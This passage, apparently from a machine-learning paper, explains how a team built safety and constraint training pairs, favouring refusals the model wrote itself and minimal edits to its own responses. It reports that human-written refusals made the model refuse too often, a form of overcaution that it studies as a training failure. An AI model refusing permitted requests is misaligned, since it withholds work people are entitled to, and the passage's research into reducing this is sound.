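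The team first used refusals written by people in its safety pairs, but these made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities because the wording was unlike its own. The team replaced them with refusals that the model had written under a special system prompt. The loss of mathematical accuracy after training on GPT-5's responses is further evidence that training on text unlike the model's own can harm its other abilities. For constraint pairs, these results favour planting a violation in a correct response that the model wrote itself, or repairing its failed response with as few changes as possible.
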